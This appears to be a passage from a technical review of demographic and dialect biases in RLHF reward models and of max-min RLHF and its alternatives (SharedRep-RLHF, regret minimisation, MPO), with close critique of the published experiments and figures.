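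Rule-based translation is a weakness of these tests. In earlier checks of one set of rules, AAL-speaking students rated the translations 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, the preference for mainstream English largely disappeared. Six models gave it significantly higher scores, nine favoured AAL, and two favoured neither. But most of these texts were tweets and none had a prompt, so they were unlike a reward model's usual training data.

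It is also unclear how an assistant should reply to someone who writes in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse, because people presumably want the correct reply to score higher, whatever dialect they prefer.

More recent work suggests that the direction of the bias varies. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that every reward model tested favoured standard English on some topics and dialect on others. Words or parts of words found only in the dialect texts scored higher in isolation than those found only in the standard texts, so the models weren't simply penalising unfamiliar vocabulary. Among models from the research institute AI2, the average gap went from 0.41 in favour of standard English with a base Llama model to 0.19 in favour of dialect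 after instruction tuning. A developer who corrected for a fixed penalty on dialect could therefore make the bias worse on some topics.

### Agreement with demographic groups, and an attempt at repair

Survey audits measure how closely a reward model's answers resemble a group's. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested reward models on ranking responses, which is closer to how they are actually used. For pairs of responses that PRISM participants had rated, they counted how often each of nine reward models ranked the pair the same way as the participant. They then compared this agreement rate across groups defined by nine characteristics, including age, gender, religion and location.

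The gap between the best-served and worst-served religious groups ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the reward model. It ranged from 3 to 8 points for both ethnicity and location, and from 1 to 6 for gender. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the uneven distribution of raters around the world, but didn't test this.

Comparing the highest group with the lowest exaggerates the differences when there are many small groups. If a group contributed only 100 comparisons, chance would often move its agreement rate by 5 points. Religion has many more categories than gender, so it would show a wider gap even if the reward models were equally likely to agree with every group. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the differences by religion were statistically significant for eight of the nine models. A low agreement rate can also mean that a group's members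 disagree with one another or rate inconsistently.

Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with reward models. Non-religious perspectives scored higher than those of any religion, and US perspectives scored higher than Latin American or Middle Eastern ones. This test is less convincing because it measures how reward models score language models' portrayals of these groups, which may be caricatures.

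The same artificial answers form the training data for their repair method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It takes pairs of answers from different groups' perspectives that the reward model scored very differently, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1)-r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big]+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2.$$

The first term reduces the difference between the two scores, and the second keeps the weights close to their original values $\theta^{(0)}$. The table shows the gap in agreement between the best-served and worst-served groups, averaged over the nine characteristics. It also shows scores on four categories of ordinary reward-model tests.

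| Reward model | Gap between groups (points) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 5.9 | 94.4 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2B, after FaRM | 3.4 | 88.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 5.5 | 91.6 | 84.9 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after FaRM | 3.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

The gap fell by more than 40% for both reward models, but their test scores also fell by about 8% on average, which is a large loss. The Llama model lost 11 points on hard chat questions, which are meant to separate good answers from merely plausible ones. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the model that did best on the test data.

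A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean anyone is better off. Li and colleagues point out that with $\lambda=0$, a reward model could meet the method's objective by giving every response the same score, which would treat all groups equally but be useless to them. More encouragingly, they report that agreement rose for poorly served groups and fell slightly for some well-served ones. But giving two groups' opinions equal scores is a different goal from predicting what each group prefers, and a developer who wants to predict a group's preferences would do better to train on that group's own choices.

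### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that two reward models trained on the same preference data can have considerably different values, so preference data cannot be the only source of skew.

One study examined ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study then compared how the models ranked 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency (individual goals and achievement) or communion (relationships with others). "Freedom" and "success" are agency words, and "love" and "family" are communion words.

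Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On another 27 prompts about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just higher scores for certain words whatever the prompt. In one pair of models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

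The two families' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). If the results followed a bell curve, a random result from the higher-scoring family would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time (own arithmetic). The families therefore overlap a great deal. Even the Llama models averaged more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3) among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

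Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models that the reward models were built on. Before any reward training, Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma 2 2B to communion words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

They then trained their own reward models from these two language models, with identical settings, to see whether preference data would remove the difference. They trained one pair on the 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, and the others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection called Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed quickly at first, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

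The amount of data mattered more than the choice of dataset, which made little difference. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models became much smaller with about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both. A Llama and a Gemma model from another team still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had used a training method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

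The choice of raters could still matter despite these results. Both datasets were general collections, and probably few of their comparisons involved questions such as whether freedom matters more than love. When the data contain little about a question, training does little to shift the reward model from its starting point. A dataset with many comparisons on that subject, from people who felt strongly about it, could have a much larger effect. A comparison by Li and colleagues offers some support for this. Two reward models based on the same Mistral language model but trained on different preference data showed gaps between religious groups of 15 and 10 points, though the models may have differed in other ways as well.

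The reward model and the policy often share a base model, because reinforcement learning tends to work better that way. The base model can then also affect the policy twice, through the reference policy and through the reward model. Suppose a reference policy outputs "Freedom" 60% of the time and "Love" 40%, and a reward model with the same leaning scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy outputs "Freedom" 80% of the time (own arithmetic). Recruiting different raters would change only the reward model's effect.

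### From scores to assistants

A reward model with skewed scores doesn't necessarily produce an equally skewed assistant. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) gave the Starling 7B reward model the question "Where are you from?" with the answer "I am from" followed by the name of a country. The model scored English-speaking Western countries high and countries in the Middle East and Africa low. On 554 Reddit questions about countries, it rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States on average. Yet the language model trained with this reward model didn't appear to pick up the bias.

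There are several possible reasons. Few training prompts are likely to have asked for opinions about countries, so the policy had little chance to learn the bias. The KL penalty may also have limited how much of it the policy learned. Users rarely ask for one-word answers, and in a long reply, a small preference for one country or value may matter little compared with accuracy, length and tone. Christian and colleagues mention earlier work in which longer responses showed similar patterns to single words, but those responses came from a search for the reward model's highest-scoring responses, not from a trained policy.

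An unbiased result in one test doesn't guarantee an unbiased assistant. Ryan and colleagues also compared language models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Alignment training increased the models' agreement with American opinion relative to their agreement with opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia. The models included the one trained with the Starling reward model.

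Some of the bias in a finished assistant arises before reward modelling. In one test, language models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and tried to guess the word. The base models did about equally badly on all three dialects. For one model based on Mistral, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on American English, 20 on Nigerian English and 15 on Indian English. Later preference training changed the results much less, so an audit of the reward model would have missed most of the gap.

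## How does max-min RLHF work, and what did its experiments show?

Pooling every rater's choices into a single reward model can erase a small group's preferences before policy training begins. Max-min RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains one shared policy to maximize the expected reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. Since one policy cannot give two opposed groups the response each likes best, max-min RLHF is a way of choosing a compromise between them.

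### The objective

The method takes its rule from social choice theory. Under the egalitarian rule, for which Chakraborty and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. Applied to RLHF, this becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big(\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]\Big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

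where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. The inner minimum picks out the group with the lowest expected reward. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group that is.

Group size doesn't appear in the formula. When a group that makes up 2% of the population has the lowest expected reward, the objective depends only on that group's reward, even if another group makes up 80%.

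The egalitarian rule is about individuals, but max-min RLHF applies it to groups. Each group's reward model still averages its members' preferences, so someone with unusual tastes can lose out within a group just as a minority loses out in pooled data.

*MPO* (2025) relates this objective to multi-objective RLHF, in which the developer gives each reward a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum. Max-min RLHF instead maximises the sum under whichever weights make it smallest. These weights put everything on the group with the lowest reward, or divide it among groups that tie for lowest.

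This guarantees a minimum average reward for any mixture of the groups. If the lowest group's expected reward is 0.5, any mixture has an average of at least 0.5. A developer who doesn't know which groups will use the system most can still rely on that minimum, as long as the reward models are right. Chakraborty and colleagues connect this guarantee to distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of statistics that optimises for the worst case in a set of possible populations.

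### Sorting raters into groups

Few preference datasets record which group a rater belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore infer the groups from the raters' choices, using a version of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Fix the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each rater, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that rater's choices taken together, and assign the rater to the model that gives the highest figure.
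3. Refit each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

Suppose a rater made three choices. The first reward model gave those choices probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, and the second gave them 30%, 40% and 60%. Multiplying gives 0.336 for the first model and 0.072 for the second, so the rater joins the first group. The third choice made no difference, because both models gave it the same probability.

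The algorithm requires data on which choices came from the same person, but not on anyone's age, politics or religion. Without that link, the comparisons are pooled, and pooled comparisons don't reveal whether raters are divided or merely indifferent. The paper's general formula for the mixture obscures this requirement because it treats every comparison separately.

The algorithm also needs several choices from each rater to group raters reliably. If one group picks A-like responses 90% of the time and the other picks them 10% of the time, then even with perfect reward models, the algorithm would put 10% of raters in the wrong group after one comparison and about 1% after five (own arithmetic).

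The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance, and the right number may not be obvious from the data. If there are too few groups, one reward model has to average the preferences of people who disagree, and a group that looks well served overall may include the worst-off people. Adding groups leaves less data for each reward model. Each rater is also assigned to a single group for all prompts, although people who agree about length may disagree about tone. Representing every combination of five independent two-sided differences would require 32 groups.

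### Training for the lowest group

The second algorithm trains the policy. At each step it estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest, and makes one PPO update using that group's reward model and the usual KL penalty. The lowest group can change from one step to the next, and the algorithm then switches to the new group's reward model.

Max-min RLHF can identify the group with the lowest reward only if rewards are comparable across the groups' reward models. People's preference comparisons determine only the gaps between scores within each model, so the developer has to decide which score counts as zero for each group.

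Two groups that want opposite things show what the procedure aims for (own arithmetic, ignoring the KL penalty). The first group's reward model scores response A at +1.1 and response B at −1.1, and the second group's scores are the reverse. The gap of 2.2 means that each group picks its favourite about 90% of the time. If the policy produces A with probability $q$, the expected rewards are

$$1.1\,(2q-1)\quad\text{and}\quad -1.1\,(2q-1).$$

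When $q$ is 60%, the first group's expected reward is 0.22 and the second's is −0.22, so the next update uses the second group's reward and makes B more likely. If the update overshoots and $q$ falls to 45%, the first group has the lower reward, and the following update uses that group's reward instead. With small enough steps, the policy settles near 50%, where both groups have an expected reward of zero, which is the highest minimum any policy can achieve.

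If the first group makes up 80% of the population and the developer maximises the average reward instead, the objective is $0.66\,(2q-1)$, which is highest when the policy always produces A. The majority's reward is then 1.1 and the minority's is −1.1. This policy gives 80% of users the response their group usually prefers, compared with 50% under the even mix.

The compromise can be better than an even mix when there are many prompts, because the expected reward is an average over all of them. Suppose the groups disagree about two prompts, and each cares more about a different one. On the prompt it cares more about, a group's reward is +2 if it gets its way and −2 if it doesn't. On the other prompt, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. A policy that favors each group on the prompt it cares more about gives both an average reward of 0.75, whereas an even mix on each prompt gives both zero.

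Some groups have preferences that don't conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a vehicle delivering goods on a small grid, where two groups live on different squares. Each group receives a reward only if the vehicle reaches its square, so a route that skips either group has a minimum reward of zero. Max-min training therefore favours a route that visits both, even if one group's reward for a visit is far larger than the other's.

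### Film reviews that are positive and short

In the first language experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for the two groups described earlier, the 80% who wanted positive reviews and the 20% who wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF had neglected the minority, but max-min RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The paper presents these results as plots, without a table of scores.

A review can be both short and positive, so this case is closer to the delivery vehicle example than to the one with opposed groups. An update can shorten a review without making it less positive, so training for one group doesn't have to undo the progress made for the other. A reward model fitted only to the minority also keeps the preference for brevity at full strength.

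The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a compatible preference that pooling nearly erased. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the max-min rule, because the researchers compared the procedure only with a single reward model and the untrained starting point. A more informative comparison would have been to fit the same two reward models and maximise the equally weighted average of their scores, which might also have produced short, positive reviews.

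### The experiments with Tulu2-7B

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposite preferences. GPT-4 acted as the raters, following a one-sentence instruction for each group. The instructions and preference data came from *Personalized Soups* (2023), a study of how to align models differently for different users.

- P1 was the pair described earlier, with one group wanting answers for an elementary school pupil and the other wanting answers that only a PhD student could follow.
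- In P2, one group wanted concise answers, and the other wanted very informative ones with all the background.
- In P3, one group wanted answers that were friendly and funny, like a close friend's. The other wanted unfriendly ones.

Each group had 40 simulated raters, 30 for training and 10 for testing. For each pair of groups, the researchers combined the 60 training raters and fitted two reward models with the EM algorithm. After the fourth round, the algorithm had placed every rater in the right group in all three pairs. This was a fairly easy test because there were exactly two groups of equal size and GPT-4 was following directly opposed instructions. Real raters usually differ by degrees, and nobody knows the correct number of groups.

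The researchers then trained a policy with max-min RLHF and compared it with policies trained with PPO on a single reward model. For the single reward models, they varied the ratio of first-group to second-group raters from 1:1 to 10:1. Each policy answered 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 judged whether its answers suited a group better than those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

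| Training | P1: pupil | P1: PhD | P2: concise | P2: informative | P3: friendly | P3: unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
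| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

With a single reward model, the second group's win rate fell steadily in P2 and P3 as its share of the raters shrank. In P1 it fell sharply at 2:1, partly recovered at 6:1 and fell again at 10:1. At 10:1 it was below 50% in all three pairs, so the trained policy suited the minority slightly less well than the starting model. With max-min RLHF, the win rate stayed above 50% for all six groups.

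### How large is the improvement?

An earlier version of the abstract claims that max-min RLHF improved win rates for minority groups by over 33%. Only one comparison in the table matches that figure, the PhD-level group in P1, where 60.00 is 33% higher than the 45.08 at 10:1. The same calculation gives 22% for P2 and 23% for P3. These are relative gains, so the 33% is about 15 percentage points.

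According to the same abstract, the average improvement is more than 16%. The two-group averages at 10:1 were 50.10, 49.97 and 50.50, and max-min RLHF raised them by 17%, 11% and 12%. Only the improvement for P1 exceeds 16%, and the mean of the three is 13% (own arithmetic). Chakraborty and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings contains neither percentage.

The 10:1 comparison also seems to change both the method and the amount of minority data. The paper describes running the EM algorithm on evenly divided raters and gives only one max-min result for each pair, so the max-min policy apparently had plenty of data from both groups, while the 10:1 policy had far less from the minority. The single reward model trained at 1:1 is a fairer baseline. Max-min RLHF beat it by 8.0 points for the PhD-level group and by 0.8 to 2.9 points for the other five groups, an average of 2.9 points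 across all six.

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. With 50 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so even a win rate of 60% is less than two standard errors from 50%. The standard error of a difference between two policies would be about ten points if they had answered different prompts. It may be smaller here because they answered the same prompts, but the paper doesn't give the prompt-by-prompt results needed to calculate it.

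The number of comparisons behind each win rate is also unclear. With 50 comparisons, every win rate would be a whole-number percentage, even if ties counted as half a win, so figures such as 51.97% and 57.50% would be impossible. The researchers may have judged some answers more than once or discarded some results. Repeated judgements would reduce the noise from the judge, but the results would still depend on which 50 prompts the test included.

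The direction of the results is more encouraging than their size. Max-min RLHF beat the 1:1 baseline for all six groups, but the same policy produced both results within each pair, so the six comparisons aren't independent. If each pair counts as one coin toss, a clean sweep would happen by chance one time in eight, compared with one in 64 for six independent tosses. This is weak evidence that max-min RLHF helps when both groups supply equal amounts of data.

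### How could one policy satisfy opposed groups?

Regardless of sample size, the two groups' win rates are oddly high when added together. A response that is easier for a child to understand than the original model's should be worse for someone who wants only a PhD student to understand it. If GPT-4 judged the same responses for both groups and always reversed its verdict, the two win rates would add up to 100%. For max-min RLHF, they add up to 117.5% in P1, 110.5% in P2 and 113.3% in P3. If GPT-4 did judge the same responses for both groups, at least 17.5% of those in P1 must have beaten the original model's by both standards.

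General quality could explain some of this, since a correct answer may beat a confused one whichever style the judge prefers. The single-reward results fit this explanation. At 1:1, the paired win rates add up to about 108% in all three pairs, while at 10:1 they add up to between 99.9% and 101%. When the groups are equal in size, their opposite tastes in style largely cancel in the pooled data, so the reward model learns what they agree on. When one group dominates, the reward model also learns that group's style, which the other group dislikes.

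Max-min training could have a similar effect. Updates for one group would tend to undo the style changes made for the other, while improvements that both groups like would accumulate. The policy would then get better at satisfying the groups' shared preferences without resolving their disagreement. This is an inference from the published figures, and the researchers didn't test it.

Another possibility, which the description of the experiment leaves open, is that the test prompts included the group's instruction. Chakraborty and colleagues write that they tested the model's ability to answer according to different groups' preferences, and that they followed *Personalized Soups*, whose method merges separately trained models to suit each user. With the instruction in the prompt, the policy could have written a simple answer for one group and a technical one for the other. High win rates for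 both groups would then be unsurprising, but they would measure how well the policy follows instructions about style.

The majority's results raise the same doubt. In the worked example, the majority's advantage fell from 1.1 to zero when the objective changed from the average to max-min. In the Tulu2-7B experiments, the majority did slightly better under max-min RLHF than under a single reward model trained at 10:1. Chakraborty and colleagues present the fact that the majority lost nothing as a strength, which it would be if the groups' preferences were compatible. But if the groups want opposite things, it suggests that the test didn't measure the conflict between them.

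Training also seems to have changed the policies' style very little. When ten raters out of eleven preferred answers a child could understand, a policy trained on their choices beat the original model by that standard only 55% of the time, though it should have won easily. A longer training run or a smaller $\beta$ might have produced a clearer test of how max-min RLHF divides the losses between opposed groups. Human judges would have helped too, since GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged whether the policies satisfied them.

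### What happens when the minority is very small

The Tulu2-7B results don't show how max-min RLHF performs when a group supplies little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different shares of minority raters. The minority's score under max-min RLHF fell as its share of the data fell. The paper reports that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data, its share in the original experiment, to come close to parity with the majority.

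This is because each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an error bound for linear reward models that shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons from the group. If a group's share of a dataset falls from 20% to 1%, it has a twentieth as many comparisons, and the bound becomes about 4.5 times as wide (own arithmetic). Max-min training then repeatedly updates the policy using the least reliable reward model. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a group with a 1% share would supply only 1,000, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do noticeably better than chance.

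A second experiment measured the loss with different groups. GPT-2 again wrote film reviews. The majority wanted short ones, while the minority's score weighted positive sentiment at 70% and brevity at 30%. The table gives the minority's average score under max-min RLHF. The same objective reached 0.808 with the true scoring rules instead of learned reward models.

| Minority's share of raters | Minority's average score |
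|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 |
| 5% | 0.628 |
| 10% | 0.647 |
| 20% | 0.673 |

Even at 20%, the minority scored 0.135 below what the objective could achieve with accurate rewards, and at 1% the shortfall was 0.218. The policy with the true rewards had to satisfy the same two groups, so errors in the reward models account for much of the loss. Mukherjee and colleagues were promoting a rival method that shares data between groups, so they had a reason to look for settings where max-min RLHF does poorly. But the weakness follows directly from fitting each reward model separately, and it affects the small groups that the method is supposed to protect.

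The results for school mathematics are less regular. Both groups wanted correct solutions, but the majority mainly wanted short ones and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. Under max-min RLHF, the minority's score was 0.239 with a 1% share, 0.137 with 5%, 0.194 with 10%, 0.317 with 15% and 0.296 with 20%. It was 0.415 when the policy trained on the true rewards. A larger minority shouldn't make its own reward model worse, so the dip at 5% probably reflects variation between training runs. The paper's margins of error for these scores are only 0.002 to 0.004, too small to explain the dip, which suggests that they don't include that variation.

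## What are the weaknesses of protecting the worst-off group, and what are the alternatives?

Max-min RLHF has three practical weaknesses. It learns little about groups that supply little data, it identifies the worst-off group by comparing reward scores that have no common zero point, and it needs a reward model for every group followed by a compute-intensive round of reinforcement learning. Researchers have proposed remedies for all three. They also disagree about whether to protect the worst-off group, because a rule that ignores group size lets a very small group shape a model that everyone uses.

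### Scores with no common zero

In the previous section's example of two opposed groups, the first group's reward model scores response A at +1.1 and response B at −1.1, the second group's scores are the reverse, and max-min training settles on an even mix. If a developer adds 3 to both of the first group's scores, they become 4.1 and 1.9. The gap is still 2.2, so the reward model predicts the same choices. But the first group's expected reward is now at least 1.9 whatever the policy does, while the second group's is never above 1.1. Every update therefore uses the second group's reward model, and the policy ends up producing B every time (own arithmetic, ignoring the KL penalty). If the developer added only 1.1, the policy would produce A 25% of the time.

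The raters' choices can't show which version is right, so the outcome depends on the arbitrary level of each reward model's scores after training. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each group, but argue that groups become comparable if every reward is a weighted sum of the same response features. That assumption does fix a zero point, but the zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to one feature of every response shifts each group's scores by a different amount without changing the gaps between responses' scores within any group.

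A developer can instead normalise the scores before comparing groups, for instance by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. *MPO* uses another correction, which gives each group the reward

$$\tilde r_u(x,y)=r_u(x,y)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\exp\big(r_u(x,y')/\beta\big)\Big].$$

Adding 3 to every score also adds 3 to the subtracted term, so the shift cancels. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, each group's favourite scores 0.59 and the other response −1.61, with or without the extra 3. Max-min training then produces the even mix again.

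The subtracted term is the highest value of the usual RLHF objective (expected reward minus KL penalty) that any policy could achieve for the group. A group therefore counts as badly off when its alignment gap is large, meaning that the shared policy scores far below the best policy for that group alone.

### Minimising regret

Decision theorists call a shortfall of this kind regret. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, define a group's regret as

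$$R_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u^*}[r_u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u],$$

where $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for that group alone. A constant added to the group's scores appears in both terms and cancels. Training then minimises the largest regret instead of maximising the lowest reward.

Max-min training and minimising the largest regret can favour different groups even when scores can be compared between groups. Suppose response A scores 1 with a group that is hard to please and 2 with everyone else, while response B scores 0.5 and 10. Max-min training always produces A, which gives the first group 0.5 more than B would and the second group 8 less. Minimising the largest regret produces B 94% of the time (own arithmetic, ignoring the KL penalty). The regret rule gives no special help to a group that does badly under every policy, because the group's best possible score is not much higher than the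 one it gets.

Using regret removes the arbitrary zero, but the scale of the rewards is still a problem. A reward gap can be large because people care a lot, or only because they choose consistently. If half of the second group's choices in the opposed example were random clicks, its raters would pick their favourite 70% of the time instead of 90%, and its gap would shrink from 2.2 to 0.85. The shared policy would then produce the first group's favourite 72% of the time, even though the second group wants its own favourite as much as before.

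The reference policy affects the result too. If it produces A 90% of the time, a policy trained only for the second group with $\beta=1$ still produces A half the time, which sets a low standard for that group. The shared policy then produces A about 84% of the time under *MPO*'s normalised objective and 74% under the regret rule (own arithmetic).

### Finding groups from three-way choices

Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm, EM-DPO, also gives each rater a probability of belonging to each group, rather than assigning the rater to only one. In the earlier example, the first group's model gave the rater's choices a combined probability of 0.336, and the second group's model gave them 0.072. If the groups are equally large, EM-DPO puts that rater 82% in the first group and 18% in the second, and the rater's choices help to train both groups' policies with those weights. An uncertain guess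 about a rater's group therefore does less damage. EM-DPO trains the policies directly, without reward models. A second algorithm then trains the shared policy by DPO and gives more weight to groups with greater regret.

No algorithm can find the groups if the data don't contain enough information to identify them. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, one choice between two responses per rater is never enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, however many raters take part. The mix becomes identifiable if each rater instead chooses once among three responses.

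Asking raters to choose among three responses instead of two can help distinguish disagreement from indifference. In a hypothetical population, half the raters rank the responses A, C, B, and the other half rank them B, C, A. Every two-way vote is a tie, as it would be if the raters were indifferent. When they choose among all three, A and B each get half the votes and C gets none, whereas indifferent raters would split evenly among the three.

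The rankings of four to nine responses that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT contained this kind of information, but splitting a ranking into pairs loses it unless the developer records which pairs came from the same ranking. The proof also assumes that raters follow the model exactly, while with real data the developer must also separate groups from noise.

### Learning about small groups from everyone

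SharedRep-RLHF, the rival method from Mukherjee and colleagues, doesn't fit each group's reward model separately. It uses the whole dataset to learn a small number $K$ of shared scoring rules, then describes each group as a blend of them:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,s_k(x,y),\qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{u,k}=1.$$

Here $s_k$ is a shared rule and $w_{u,k}$ is its weight for group $u$. If a language model describes each response by 1,000 features, a separate reward model for a group has to learn 1,000 weights from that group's data. With two shared rules, the group's data only have to determine one number, the proportion in which the rules are blended. The policy then trains on the max-min objective as before.

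The table compares the minority's average score under the two methods on the film-review and mathematics tasks from the previous section. The film-review task has two shared rules, and the mathematics task has sixteen.

| Minority's share | Films: max-min | Films: SharedRep | Maths: max-min | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
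| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF did better at every minority share, and its advantage was largest for the smallest minority. In mathematics, it did better at minority shares up to 10% and worse at 15% and 20%. A plausible reason is that a blend of shared rules can't represent a group's preferences exactly, and the resulting error outweighs the benefit of sharing once the group has enough data of its own. That doesn't explain why SharedRep-RLHF's own score fell as the minority grew.

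Mukherjee and colleagues also compared each policy with one trained on the true rewards. Neither method beat that policy on more than 32% of prompts in any setting, so both fell well short of what the max-min objective could achieve with accurate rewards. The abstract's gain of "up to 20% in win rate" comes from the mathematics task with a 5% minority, where max-min RLHF had its unexplained dip. With a 20% minority, max-min RLHF was ahead by nine percentage points.

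The theory is weaker than the experiments. One lemma gives an error bound for every group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, but each group's weights have to be learned from that group's own comparisons. If a group supplied no comparisons, nothing would determine its weights, so the bound can't hold for every group. Another lemma identifies the worst-off group as the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. This can't be true for arbitrary rewards, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

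Sharing also helps only as far as the groups' preferences overlap. In the film task, both groups valued brevity, so the model could learn about length from the majority's choices. If two groups had opposite tastes, the model could learn much less about one from the other's choices.

### Combining finished policies

*MPO* addresses the cost and instability of reinforcement learning with several reward models. The developer first trains a separate policy for each group or goal, for example with DPO, and then combines them. For the normalised max-min objective, the best shared policy is

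$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{k}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k},$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. The developer finds the weights by sampling responses from the reference policy and adjusting $\lambda$ in small steps, with no further training of the language models.

Multiplying probabilities favours responses that are reasonably likely under every policy. Suppose one policy produces A 80% of the time, B 1% and C 19%, and the other produces A 1%, B 80% and C 19%. Choosing one of the policies at random for each answer would give C 19% of the time. The product with equal weights gives C 52% of the time (own arithmetic), because A and B each have a probability of only 1% under one of the policies.

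The main experiment combined the goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using Qwen 2.5-7B. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the reference model. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates, which a max-min method should raise. Reward Soups averages the three models with equal weights.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
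| Max-min RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MPO came first both times, but its lead was narrow with the smaller $\beta$, where all three methods' responses were less helpful than the reference model's. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since max-min RLHF used three ready-made reward models while MPO used policies trained on the experiment's own data. One user might also want all three goals met together, so the results don't show how MPO would handle groups of people with opposed values.

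MPO saves computation in training but needs more memory afterwards, because every separate policy has to run whenever the combined one generates text. A developer who adds another goal has to find new weights. The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time, so the developer has to approximate the formula. If a small group's policy is poor because the group supplied little data, that policy's errors carry over into the combined one.

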